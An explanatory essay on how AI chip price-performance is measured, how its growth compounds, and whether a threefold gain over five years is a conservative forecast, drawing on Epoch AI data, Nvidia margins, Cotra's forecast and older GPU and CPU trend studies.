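# Hardware price-performance over five years, and whether a threefold gain is a conservative baseline

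## What price-performance measures and what threefold in five years means

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computing performance that a dollar of hardware buys. It matters to AI forecasts because training and running large models takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, and price-performance determines how much of it a given budget covers. Forecasters looking a few years ahead have to assume some amount of improvement, and a gain of about threefold over five years is a common round figure. Some people consider that a cautious minimum, some consider it roughly what will happen, and others think it is more than a prudent planner should count on.

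Analysts who disagree about the future of chips are often also measuring different things. "Performance" and "price" each have several reasonable definitions, and the growth rate analysts find depends on which ones they use.

### Performance

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which splits into calculations that don't depend on one another, so an accelerator suits it far better than the general-purpose processor (CPU) of an ordinary computer. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed to draw images. Nvidia is the main supplier. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom accelerators, which cloud companies design for their own data centres.

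Makers rate these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the chip that most later comparisons use as their unit, has a specified peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI chips and models. The same survey reports that training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of the peak in practice.

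"16-bit" refers to the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also allows smaller circuits and means less data to move, so the same piece of silicon can do more operations per second. Across the chips in its database, Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit arithmetic runs about 11 times as fast as ordinary FP32, and 8-bit integer arithmetic about 13 times as fast, when the chip uses its tensor cores (circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication). An analyst who compares an old chip's FP32 speed with a new chip's FP8 speed will therefore report a very large gain, much of which comes from the change of format.

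Export-control lawyers faced the same problem and found a partial remedy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a US rule restricting sales of advanced chips, defines total processing performance (TPP) as peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. The H100 scores about 15,800 in either format, since halving the bits doubles its speed. Where a chip's formats give different scores, the rule takes the highest. TPP lets analysts compare chips across formats, but it leaves out the real speedup a developer gets by learning to train in 8 bits instead of 16.

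None of these measures covers memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from or write to its memory. The H100's bandwidth is about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. To use its full 16-bit (FP16) speed, the chip has to perform about 300 operations on every byte it fetches. Large matrix multiplications in training can require that many, but generating text for a single user, one word at a time, usually doesn't. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the ratio of FP16 speed to memory bandwidth in Nvidia's best data-centre chips has grown by 30.2% a year.

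### Price

The narrowest price covers only the chip on its card or module. Epoch AI uses this price in its current series on chip performance per dollar, with the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Most of these chips have no list price, so the figures come from reported transactions and executives' statements. Google and Amazon didn't sell their accelerators directly in the period, so the series uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Those figures exclude the kind of margin Nvidia charges, which makes custom accelerators look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

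Another Epoch AI analysis divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the host machine and the links between chips. Total cost of ownership also includes the network, the building and the electricity over the hardware's life. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, put this total cost at $50,000 for one H100's worth of processing in 2023 and projected $15,000 for 2027.

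Another measure is rent, the hourly charge for using a chip in someone else's data centre. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on forecasting compute, recommends it as a useful proxy because rent has to cover hardware and energy plus a markup. But a shortage of chips can push rents up even in a year when the technology improved.

The measured growth rate also depends on whether prices are adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's current series grows by 49% a year in constant dollars (prices adjusted to one reference date) and by 45% in nominal dollars. Price-performance can also be expressed as either FLOP/s per dollar, the rate of computation a dollar buys, or FLOP per dollar, the total computation. To get the total, the analyst multiplies the rate by the seconds of use, which requires assuming a working life for the chip. Epoch AI assumed two years in its 2023 survey. The growth rate is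 the same for both measures if the assumed life stays fixed.

Two accurate price-performance charts can show different slopes if they use different measures. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) plots 32-bit peak speed against purchase price and leaves out running costs, while Epoch AI's current series uses TPP.

### The arithmetic of threefold

A threefold rise over five years is equivalent to growth of 24.6% a year, because each year's gain builds on the last and the fifth root of three is 1.246. Dividing the total gain of 200% by five gives 40% a year, which is too high because it ignores compounding. Steady growth of 40% a year would produce a 5.4-fold rise over five years.

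In general, with an annual growth rate g and a multiple M after n years:

- M = (1 + g)^n, and so g = M^(1/n) − 1
- doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), and tenfold time = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)
- yearly fall in the cost of an operation = g / (1 + g)

A threefold gain in price-performance over five years is equivalent to a doubling every 3.15 years, or a tenfold gain in about ten and a half years. The cost of an operation falls by 19.7% a year, reaching one third of its starting level after five years. The last column of the table shows what a computation that costs $100 million today would cost in five years, with everything else held fixed, including the software and the share of peak speed achieved.

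| Annual gain | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time | Tenfold time | Five-year multiple | $100 million computation after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.3 years | 24.2 years | 1.6 | $62.1 million |
| 20% | 16.7% | 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 2.5 | $40.2 million |
| 24.6% | 19.7% | 3.15 years | 10.5 years | 3.0 | $33.3 million |
| 30% | 23.1% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 3.7 | $26.9 million |
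| 40% | 28.6% | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 5.4 | $18.6 million |
| 50% | 33.3% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 7.6 | $13.2 million |

People confuse the annual gain in performance per dollar with the annual fall in cost. Someone who takes 24.6% off the cost each year, instead of 19.7%, will price the job at $24.4 million and unknowingly assume a fourfold improvement. The gap between the two percentages widens at higher rates. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, assumes that the dollar cost of FP16 speed falls by 30% a year, which is a gain of 43% a year in speed per dollar, or nearly sixfold in five years.

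### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a dense chip doubles about every two years. If performance per dollar grew at the same rate, it would rise 5.7-fold (2^2.5) in five years, which makes threefold seem conservative. But getting from more transistors to more performance per dollar takes two further steps, and neither is guaranteed.

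More transistors used to bring more speed almost automatically because of Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor k, and its voltage and current fall by the same factor, it switches k times faster and uses 1/k² of the power. It also takes up 1/k² of the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Each generation of chips could therefore hold more transistors and run them at a higher clock speed without getting hotter.

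In the mid-2000s, chip designers had to stop lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, because below a certain voltage transistors leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, a smaller, faster transistor uses about as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice the heat on the same area. Clock speeds stalled as a result. *Transformative AI and Compute* reproduces data in which CPU speed keeps pace with transistor counts until about 2005 and then falls behind.

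Designers put the extra transistors into more processing cores instead, and later into circuits for one kind of task. That helps only when the work splits into parallel pieces. Matrix multiplication splits very well, which is why AI chips kept improving, at times faster than the transistor count alone would suggest, while gains in ordinary processors slowed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. Epoch AI checked that claim against GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found it strongly overstated.

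Speed per chip also does not translate directly into speed per dollar. Launch prices of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* If a chip line's speed followed Moore's law exactly while its price rose at that rate, its price-performance would only double in five years. Part of the gain in speed also comes from using more silicon. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100, but attributed a factor of 2.4 to a larger die, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for better technology.

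### Fitting a trend

Analysts estimate most of the growth rates in this debate by plotting the logarithm of each chip's price-performance against its release date and finding the straight line that fits best. If price-performance P grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm follows the line log10 P = a + bt, where t is time in years. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and the doubling time is 0.301/b years.

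Epoch AI's study of 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021 found that price-performance at 32-bit precision grew 32% a year (a slope of 0.122 on a log10 scale). At that rate, it doubles every 2.46 years and increases a little over fourfold in five. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 2.24 to 2.72 years, which corresponds to a five-year multiple of between 3.6 and 4.7.

Threefold lies below that whole range, but this doesn't establish that it is conservative. The interval measures only how precisely the data determine the slope of the trend, assuming that these chips scatter around one straight line. It doesn't account for the chance that the slope changes after the last data point, and Epoch AI said that the study was not a projection. It also doesn't account for the choice of chips. When the same researchers kept only the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, the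 doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years, with an interval of 2.54 to 3.52. That interval corresponds to a gain of 2.7 to 3.9 times in five years, which includes threefold.

The shape of the curve is another assumption. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, argues from 123 years of data that the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and it takes seriously a 1,000-fold gain in seven years. Threefold every five years would give less than fivefold in seven. I would not call the 1,000-fold gain likely, but a confidence interval around a straight line can't exclude it, because the interval assumes that the line is straight.

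Short windows have their own problems. Epoch AI's current series covers twelve quarters, from 2023 to 2025, in which price-performance was nearly flat for a year and a half and then about doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. These quarters are not independent measurements because they share a handful of products. Errors in the price data also matter more over a short window. Grace (2017), who tried to measure a few recent years of progress, complained of "conflicting numbers everywhere" and remarked that mistakes that make a short chart useless matter little on charts spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. If the true gain is threefold and the analyst overestimates the starting price by 25%, the measured gain is 3.75-fold.

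### What "conservative" means

A central estimate is a figure that the outcome is about as likely to exceed as to fall short of. A conservative baseline is one that the outcome will very probably exceed, say nine times in ten. Whether threefold is conservative depends on the forecaster's expectations. It is a conservative baseline for someone who expects fivefold and sees little chance of less than threefold, but a central estimate for someone who expects threefold.

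People also use "conservative" loosely, to mean the lower of two estimates. *To Store or To Regenerate?* calls its 30% yearly fall in cost the more conservative choice, compared with the 41% fall it found when newer chips could use lower-precision formats. A 30% yearly fall still implies about a sixfold gain over five years, twice the threefold baseline. Which assumption is cautious also depends on the decision. A company budgeting for chips is safer assuming slow improvement, while a government worried about how soon dangerous systems become cheap to build is safer assuming fast improvement.

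Threefold is best treated as a round planning figure. Published forecasts are close to it but don't match it exactly. According to the summary in *Transformative AI and Compute*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years, which is fourfold in five. Cotra's report also outlined how better transistors, chips specialised for deep learning and cheaper manufacture might produce a 144-fold gain over about twenty years, an average of 3.5-fold every five years. Dean's figure is a 3.3-fold fall in total cost of ownership over four years, two of which had already passed when he published.

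People who say that "threefold is low" often combine two claims. One is that hardware performance per dollar will more than triple. The other is that hardware improvement, whatever its rate, is a poor guide to how much computation AI developers will use, since they can also spend more, run their chips for longer and find algorithms that need less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computation used to train frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, against 1.49 times a year for chip performance per dollar since 2023. With a gap that wide, the second claim could hold even if performance per dollar rose by much less than threefold, so it is not evidence for the first.

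## The case that threefold is a cautious floor

People who treat threefold as a floor argue from measured growth. Tripling in five years requires growth of 24.6% a year, and most of the trends that analysts have fitted to AI chips are steeper, some of them twice as steep. Anyone who forecasts threefold is therefore already assuming a marked slowdown. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measures for 2023 to 2025, price-performance would triple in two years and nine months, and could then stay flat for the rest of the five years without falling short of the forecast.

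### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

The 49% comes from an analysis that Epoch AI published in August 2026. A trend fitted to chip models gives a product that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a bestseller. Epoch AI instead combined its estimates of quarterly sales with prices for 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei and one each from Amazon and Cambricon. For each quarter Q it calculated

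performance per dollar (Q) = Σ [TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)] / Σ [priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)]

where the sums run over every chip i. The top line is the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips sold in the quarter, and the bottom line is all the money spent on them. Each chip thus counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it. Epoch AI used the consumer price index to put the prices in constant 2025 dollars.

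By this measure, a dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. A log-linear fit to the twelve quarterly values gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Five years at those rates would give a 7.3-fold gain, with a range of 4.7 to 12.6. Epoch AI's dashboard still listed 49% as the current figure in November 2026.

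The fitted rate is somewhat high. Price-performance barely moved at first and then climbed steeply, and a line fitted to a curve of that shape is steeper than a line drawn from the first point to the last. Measured from end to end, the gain was 2.5-fold in eleven quarters, or about 40% a year. At that rate, the gain over five years would be 5.4-fold, still well above threefold.

The series has a flat stretch because the H100 was far faster than the older A100, but Nvidia raised the price nearly in proportion. In the table behind the series, an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. On that scale, the A100 stood at 0.63 in early 2023 and the H100 at 0.80, so buyers who moved to the new chip got only 27% more performance per dollar. From 2023 to mid-2024 the average grew by 6% a year, a pace that would give a 1.3-fold gain in five years.

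Nvidia then released its next generation, Blackwell. By late 2025, the GB200 was at 1.76 and its successor, the GB300, was at 2.33. The two chips went from a fifth of the spending in the table at the end of 2024 to nearly four fifths a year later, and the average was roughly doubling each year during that shift. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The gain from 2023 to 2024 was only 23%.

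The 49% therefore combines one weak product change with one strong one, and extending it to 2031 means guessing which kind comes next. If every generation improved on the last as little as the H100 did on the A100, two or three generations would not triple performance per dollar. Going by the dates in the methodology of Epoch AI's sales database, the A100 began shipping in June 2020 and the GB300 in mid-2025. Between those two chips, performance per dollar rose about 3.6-fold based on the A100's 2023 price, which is not far above threefold. The gain would be larger based on the A100's price when new, which was probably higher, since Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server listed at $199,000 in 2020.

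The series ends just before Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Whether Rubin resembles Blackwell or the H100 in price-performance depends as much on its price as on its speed.

Epoch AI acknowledges several limits to its analysis. The analysis covers only three years, because sales data before 2023 are sparse and the estimates for 2026 are not yet complete. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets, while real speed depends on software, memory, networking and the workload. It counts chips sold, including some that were not yet running. It lowers the H100 line's price each year but gives every other chip one price for the whole period, so it misses later discounts on those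 chips.

Those prices are estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong for the growth rate to be as low as 24.6% a year. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and the GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. The table shows a 2.9-fold gain from the H100 in early 2023 to the GB300 in late 2025. Using the lowest H100 price and the highest GB300 price in those ranges reduces the gain to about 2.3-fold, which is still 35% a year. These prices exclude the rest of the server. One cost breakdown puts a complete H100 server 38% above the price of its eight GPUs, and Epoch AI thinks the premium on Blackwell racks is broadly similar, so including the rest of the server would lower the level of the series more than its slope.

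How safe threefold looks also depends on when the five years begin. For a forecast made in early 2023, most of the gain had already occurred by the end of 2025, and growth of about 8% a year from then would complete the tripling by early 2028. A forecast that starts at the end of 2026 depends entirely on the gains from Rubin and its successors.

### Custom accelerators and Nvidia's margin

Amazon and Google make the most cost-effective chips in Epoch AI's table. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price is 1, Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4 and Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9. If chips four to six times as cost-effective as an H100 are already on sale, a threefold gain in five years seems almost too cautious an estimate.

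But Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's peak speed, and the v6e about nine tenths. Their price sets them apart, because the H100's $26,000 includes Nvidia's profit, while Epoch AI counts the custom chips at what Google and Amazon pay to have them made.

To estimate that figure for the TPUs, Epoch AI first adds up the costs of the logic die (the silicon that computes), the memory, the advanced packaging that joins the two, and the remaining parts. These total $1,600 to $1,900 for a v6e. It then adds the profit of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production cost, so price = cost / (1 − margin). At the 60% margin Epoch AI thinks likely, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. The median estimate of what Google pays for a v6e is $4,100. For Trainium2, Epoch AI relies on the research firm SemiAnalysis,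 which puts the cost to Amazon at around $4,000.

Nvidia's markup is much larger. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a gross margin of about 80% on the B200, a Blackwell chip. At that margin, the v6e would be priced near $8,750, and its score would drop from 5.9 to about 2.8, not far above the GB300's. Trainium2 would be priced at about $20,000 and score slightly below the H100. This slightly understates Trainium2's score, because the $4,000 cost already includes some profit for Amazon's design partners. Even so, most of these chips' apparent lead comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than from better engineering.

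Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports two smaller advantages claimed by Google. In Google's own benchmarks, the v6e has about four times the price-performance of rented H100s on language models. Google also claims that Ironwood, a newer TPU, has a total cost of ownership about 44% below that of a GB200 server, which would be a 1.8-fold advantage if the two systems did equal work.

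The generous pricing does not explain the growth rate in the series. Trainium2 and the v6e made up only about 5% of the spending in the last quarter of 2025. With only Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 included, the average rises 2.8-fold between the first quarter and the last, from 0.75 to 2.13, which is slightly more than for all chips together.

The custom chips do help the case for a floor by showing how far prices could fall without technical progress. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. That is below the margin on the B200 alone, as Epoch AI expects, because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger assemblies that probably have lower margins. If competition pushed the margin from 75% down to the 60% that Broadcom probably earns on TPUs, and production costs stayed the same, prices would fall by 37.5% and performance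 per dollar would rise 1.6-fold. Better chips would then have to supply only another 1.9-fold for a threefold gain, or about 13% a year.

Some of this may already have happened. SemiAnalysis put the gross margin on the H100 above 85%. If that was right, and 80% is right for the B200, Nvidia's lower markup on the newer chip raised performance per dollar by about a third. However, the two figures come from different firms, and an error of a few points in either would change the result a great deal.

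Nvidia's gross margin can fall only by a limited amount, and the fall can't be repeated. The company also expects the fall to be small. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter, called that the bottom, and expected 72% to 73% in the next fiscal year. A lower margin helps buyers only when it comes from lower prices. Memory makes up nearly half of the B200's production cost, so a rise in memory prices would reduce Nvidia's margin without reducing what its customers pay.

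Some buyers are also avoiding the markup by switching to custom chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of two million H100s, double that of the previous quarter's shipments. As such chips take a larger share of spending, the spending-weighted average price-performance will rise even if no chip improves. This saves Google money, but a laboratory that rents TPUs benefits only to the extent that Google passes the saving on.

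### The longer record

Three years is a short basis for a five-year forecast, so those who consider threefold a cautious floor also cite an older and longer record. In 2022, Epoch AI merged two existing GPU datasets, removing duplicates and cards from before 2006, when GPUs were not yet built for general computation. The overall trend across the remaining 470 GPU models implies about a fourfold gain in five years. The researchers also fitted trends to subsets of the data. The table converts their results into five-year multiples and adds the newer series. The ranges are 95% intervals for the 2022 study and a 90% interval for the spending-weighted series.

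| Trend in performance per dollar | Years covered | Doubling time | Five-year multiple | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 4.1 | 3.6–4.7 |
| 91 GPUs with known 16-bit speeds | to 2021 | 2.3 years | 4.5 | 2.6–7.8 |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | to 2021 | 2.07 years | 5.3 | 3.0–9.5 |
| 57 GPUs, the best in each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 3.2 | 2.7–3.9 |
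| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 7.3 | 4.7–12.6 |

Every central figure exceeds three, though the one for the best GPU in each month does so only narrowly.

The machine-learning row looks like the most relevant one for AI. Epoch AI went through 75 papers on milestone models, listed the 42 kinds of GPU that their developers had used, and found 26 of them in its collection. Yet the researchers did not trust the faster rate. The older GPUs on that list were middling value for their time, while the recent ones were among the best available. Laboratories may have become willing to spend more on good hardware, so the trend may partly reflect a change in what they bought. The difference from the full collection was also not statistically significant. The researchers preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two years or above three implausible.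 Doubling times of two to three years correspond to five-year gains of 3.2-fold to 5.7-fold.

Even the slow end of that range is above threefold, but that is about all the support the older record gives the floor, and it is weaker than the support from the 2026 series. Earlier analysts' estimates also varied far more widely. According to Epoch AI, they put the time for a tenfold gain at anywhere from about six years to about fifteen, and fifteen years would mean only a 2.2-fold gain in five.

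The 1.7-year doubling time since 2023 is outside the range that Epoch AI called plausible in 2022. Progress may have sped up, but the two studies also measure different things. The older one covers the 32-bit speed of graphics cards of all kinds, most of which were not bought for AI, while the newer one covers AI accelerators and uses a measure that counts low-precision arithmetic.

The worry about shopping habits applies to the newer series too, since a spending-weighted average rises whenever buyers switch to better-value chips that were already on sale. But here buyers switched soon after the new chips came out, and the price-performance of Nvidia's best-value chip improved about as fast as that of the average purchase.

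A longer comparison in the August 2026 analysis also gives a rate of 49% a year. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2016, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years. But a rate based on two chips depends heavily on which two are chosen, and the P100 was the last of its line without tensor cores, so the comparison includes a one-time gain from their introduction in 2017.

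### Huang's law

Far higher growth rates circulate under the name of Huang's law. In 2018 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the company's GTC conference that its GPUs had sped up molecular dynamics simulations 25-fold in five years. He compared this with tenfold for Moore's law, as The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* records. A 25-fold gain in five years is 90% a year, or a doubling every 13 months. (Huang's version of Moore's law was itself a fast one: the usual version gives 5.7-fold.)

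Perry (2018), in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*, reports Huang's argument that the industry should count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as circuits.

Nvidia has since restated the law in terms of AI. Merritt's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote* describes it as a doubling of AI performance every year. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* says the company's research team helped make a single GPU 1,000 times as fast at inference (running a trained model) over a decade. Either rate amounts to a gain of about 32-fold in five years.

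None of these figures accounts for price. The launch prices of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs rise 22.7% a year, or 2.8-fold in five years. Dividing Huang's original 25-fold figure by 2.8 gives about ninefold. If that were a sound estimate of price-performance, threefold would be a very cautious floor.

Huang's law is not a sound estimate of the rate of progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* objects that it covers only a few recent chip generations and mixes number formats from FP16 down to FP4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate. When each halving of the bits doubles the speed, going from 16 bits to 4 alone makes a chip four times faster, and there is little room to reduce the bits further.

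That objection can't apply to the 2018 claim, because Nvidia's chips had no native support for FP4 until 2024. The weakness of the original claim is that it describes one scientific application and includes gains from better simulation code, which a forecaster of hardware price-performance should not count. The case for a floor is stronger without Huang's law, because the spending-weighted series already exceeds threefold and, unlike Huang's law, accounts for prices.

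### Growth since 1900

A more radical argument is that any constant growth rate is too low. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* starts from a chart in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which plots the computation a dollar could buy through the twentieth century. The points bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The post adds a point for 2023, a $270 AMD graphics card, and finds it still on the curve. By the post's fit, the doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years. Even if it stopped shrinking there, price-performance would rise about 40-fold in five years.

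The post argues that each way of building computers starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. It uses this pattern to explain why recent studies find doubling times of two to three years. A study of GPUs alone covers one such technology, perhaps in its later, slower phase. Long-run growth continues because another technology takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. The post does not say what would replace the GPU, but argues that over the past hundred years, anyone who extended a constant growth rate by a decade would have guessed too low.

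Replies to the post raise several objections. One commenter asks for a theoretical reason to fit such a curve at all and points to physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, and a practical machine would need perhaps a hundred times kT to overcome thermal noise. The post's author answers that the argument is about performance per dollar, which can improve without faster chips if cheaper manufacturing and economies of scale lower prices. That is fair, though a 1,000-fold gain in seven years would need an enormous fall in prices. The author also concedes that the fit was "eyeballed".

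Another commenter suggests that ordinary competition could cut the price of computation about tenfold, because press reports had put Nvidia's margins at 80% to 90% of the sale price. A former chip designer replies that such figures may omit testing and packaging and do omit research, which keeps the trend going. The designer also considers AMD, because the curve's newest point is an AMD card. In 2023 AMD had an operating income of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so it had little room to cut prices.

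The same designer offers the strongest evidence against an accelerating trend. In Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computation available in each period, one 100-fold gain took the six years from 1997 to 2003, the next took nine years, and the one after that took eleven. Faster-than-exponential growth would make those intervals shorter over time.

Even these figures are consistent with the threefold floor. A 100-fold gain in eleven years is equivalent to an eightfold gain in five, and the five-year gain would fall to threefold only if the 100-fold gain took 21 years. But the list follows a handful of record-setting bargains. When Epoch AI took the best-value GPU in every month from 2006 to 2021, it found a five-year gain of only 3.2-fold.

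## The case that threefold is about what to expect

People who treat threefold as the likely outcome think that 2023 to 2025 was an unusually good stretch. They rely on longer data series, many of which imply a gain of 2 to 4.5 times over five years. A more direct test is to compare one of Nvidia's leading chips with its successor about five years later and calculate how much more speed a dollar bought.

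### Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of leading data-centre hardware improves by about 30% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*). At that rate, it doubles every 2.6 years and rises 3.7-fold in five. On that view, threefold is a central estimate that leans slightly low. Growth below 24.6% a year would fall short of threefold, and studies of much the same chips often disagree by more than that 5.4-point difference.

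The estimate uses the server-based price, one eighth of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia machine, which Epoch AI adjusted for inflation:

real price = release price × (price index in October 2022 / price index at release)

The H100 came out in October 2022. The index tracks producer prices in the data industry, not consumer prices. If the industry's prices rose more slowly than consumer prices, adjusting by this index raises the old prices by less and produces a smaller gain. Our World in Data uses consumer prices for its own series, reasoning that they show what else the buyer could have bought with the money, but its staff say the choice isn't obvious.

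Including the server can change the growth rate of performance per dollar as well as the price level. Suppose a GPU's price rises from $10,000 to $30,000 while the rest of the server stays at $5,000 per GPU. The chip then costs three times as much, but the total per GPU rises only 2.3-fold, so the growth factor for performance per dollar is 29% higher than it would be using the chip price alone.

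Other researchers have reached similar figures from different data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* summarises work by Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a given amount of GPU speed fell by about 24% a year, a 3.9-fold gain in price-performance over five years. Their data mixed laptop, desktop and data-centre chips and left out tensor cores.

*How Much Progress* itself finds a higher rate. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year, or 5.5-fold in five years, and FP32 speed per dollar grew 31% a year, or 3.9-fold. The paper attributes the difference from Epoch AI's result to two choices. It covers one maker, while Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices from many makers. It also switches to the tensor-core speed as soon as a chip has tensor cores, while Epoch AI analyses tensor cores separately from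 ordinary circuits.

That switch gives the series a large one-time step. According to the paper, FP16 circuits in 2016 and tensor cores from 2017 raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Its trends for the fastest chip of each year, 68.7% annual growth in speed and 22.7% in price, imply that speed per dollar grew 37.5% a year, or about 309-fold in 18 years. Without the tenfold step, the gain is 31-fold, which is 21% a year and only 2.6-fold in five years. This crude correction probably goes too far, because some hardware progress does come in big steps. But a forecaster who projects the full 37.5% is assuming another step of that size.

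### Cotra's forecast

Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years around 2025, and she expected progress then to be faster than in the recent past. Epoch AI quotes her as putting the doubling time for about 2008 to 2018 at three to four years, which is a 2.4-fold to 3.2-fold gain over five years.

She didn't expect the faster pace to last. In her model, price-performance follows a logistic curve, growing by a steady percentage at first and then flattening out. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, it levels off after a millionfold gain by 2100. A millionfold gain over 80 years averages 2.4-fold every five years, so threefold lies between her early rate and that average.

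Her 144-fold gain over about twenty years is the product of five factors. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and design choices specific to deep learning, such as low-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips, contribute 6. The remaining three factors are 2 each:

- Chipmakers spread their research costs over more years because designs change less often.
- Buyers keep each chip for longer, for the same reason.
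- Larger volumes and closer optimisation bring down the cost of hardware relative to the electricity it uses.

Two of these factors depend on progress slowing down. If new designs stop improving much, old ones become cheaper to make and are worth keeping, so the cost of computation can continue to fall. If this is right, it is a reason to expect moderate growth rather than a sudden halt. Cotra considered the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model.

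### AI Impacts and the older series

Cotra's estimate of three to four years for the 2010s is similar to what AI Impacts, Grace's research project, had been finding. Many AI forecasts at the time assumed that computing became ten times cheaper every four years, and Grace wanted to know whether that was still true.

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that FP32 performance per dollar rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years, based on peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia. It also used old copies of a list of the 50 best-value graphics cards from Passmark, a website that runs its own speed tests. Performance per dollar at the list's 95th percentile, chosen to avoid unusual bargains, doubled every 3.7 years. Neither dataset showed a slowdown between 2011 and 2017, so any break with the four-year rule had probably come earlier.

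AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, replaced launch prices with what shops were charging. It drew on 38,138 Passmark prices for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020, removed the cheapest 5% in each short period and fitted a trend to the best value that remained. The time for a tenfold gain depended heavily on the kind of arithmetic:

- about 17 years in FP32
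- about 10 years in FP16
- about 5 years in FP16 fused multiply-adds, the combined multiply-and-add step that tensor cores perform

Bergal's study suggested that the faster FP16 rates might be a catch-up effect, as designers gave more of the chip to low-precision circuits. Epoch AI later restated the three results as doubling times of 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years, which differ slightly from those implied by Bergal's rounded summary. Epoch AI gave the fused figure little weight because it was based on nine data points.

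Older data on processors show faster gains. AI Impacts found that CPU price-performance had risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or 4.5-fold every five years. In a 2001 study, the economist William Nordhaus found a doubling every 1.6 years, or nearly ninefold every five years, though he measured instructions per second, not floating-point operations.

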